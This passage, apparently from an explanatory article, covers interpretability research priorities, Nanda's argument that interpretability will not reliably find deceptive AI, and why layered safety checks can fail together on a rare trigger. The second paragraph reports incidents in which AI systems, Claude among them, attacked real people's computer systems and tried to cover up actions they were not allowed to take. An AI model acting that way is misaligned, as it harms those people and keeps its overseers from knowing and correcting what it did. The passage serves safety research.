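Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar shift on 3 December 2026. According to Lindsey, the team used to focus on understanding networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the previous year, it had given more weight to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write out and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

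Lindsey attributes the change partly to recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real people's computer systems or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators often need to know what the model was "thinking" or which part of the situation influenced it. Because these questions concern a particular event, researchers can make progress without a complete account of the network. The shift therefore makes interpretability more useful after a known failure, but does less to help find losses that nobody has noticed.

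Nanda argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that no current approach, internal or behavioural, is likely to show with high confidence that an advanced model is safe. He recommends using interpretability as one layer of protection among several. If two checks each miss 10% of dangerous models and their errors are independent, only 1% of dangerous models will get past both.

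Independence is a strong assumption, and it failed in the experiment John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986, which used 27 versions of a program. If both checks use the same prompts, both may miss a rare trigger, and the second then adds nothing. Auditors can make shared failures less likely by choosing checks with different weaknesses, such as searching the training data for possible triggers, testing how the model responds to them and retraining a copy to look for hidden abilities.
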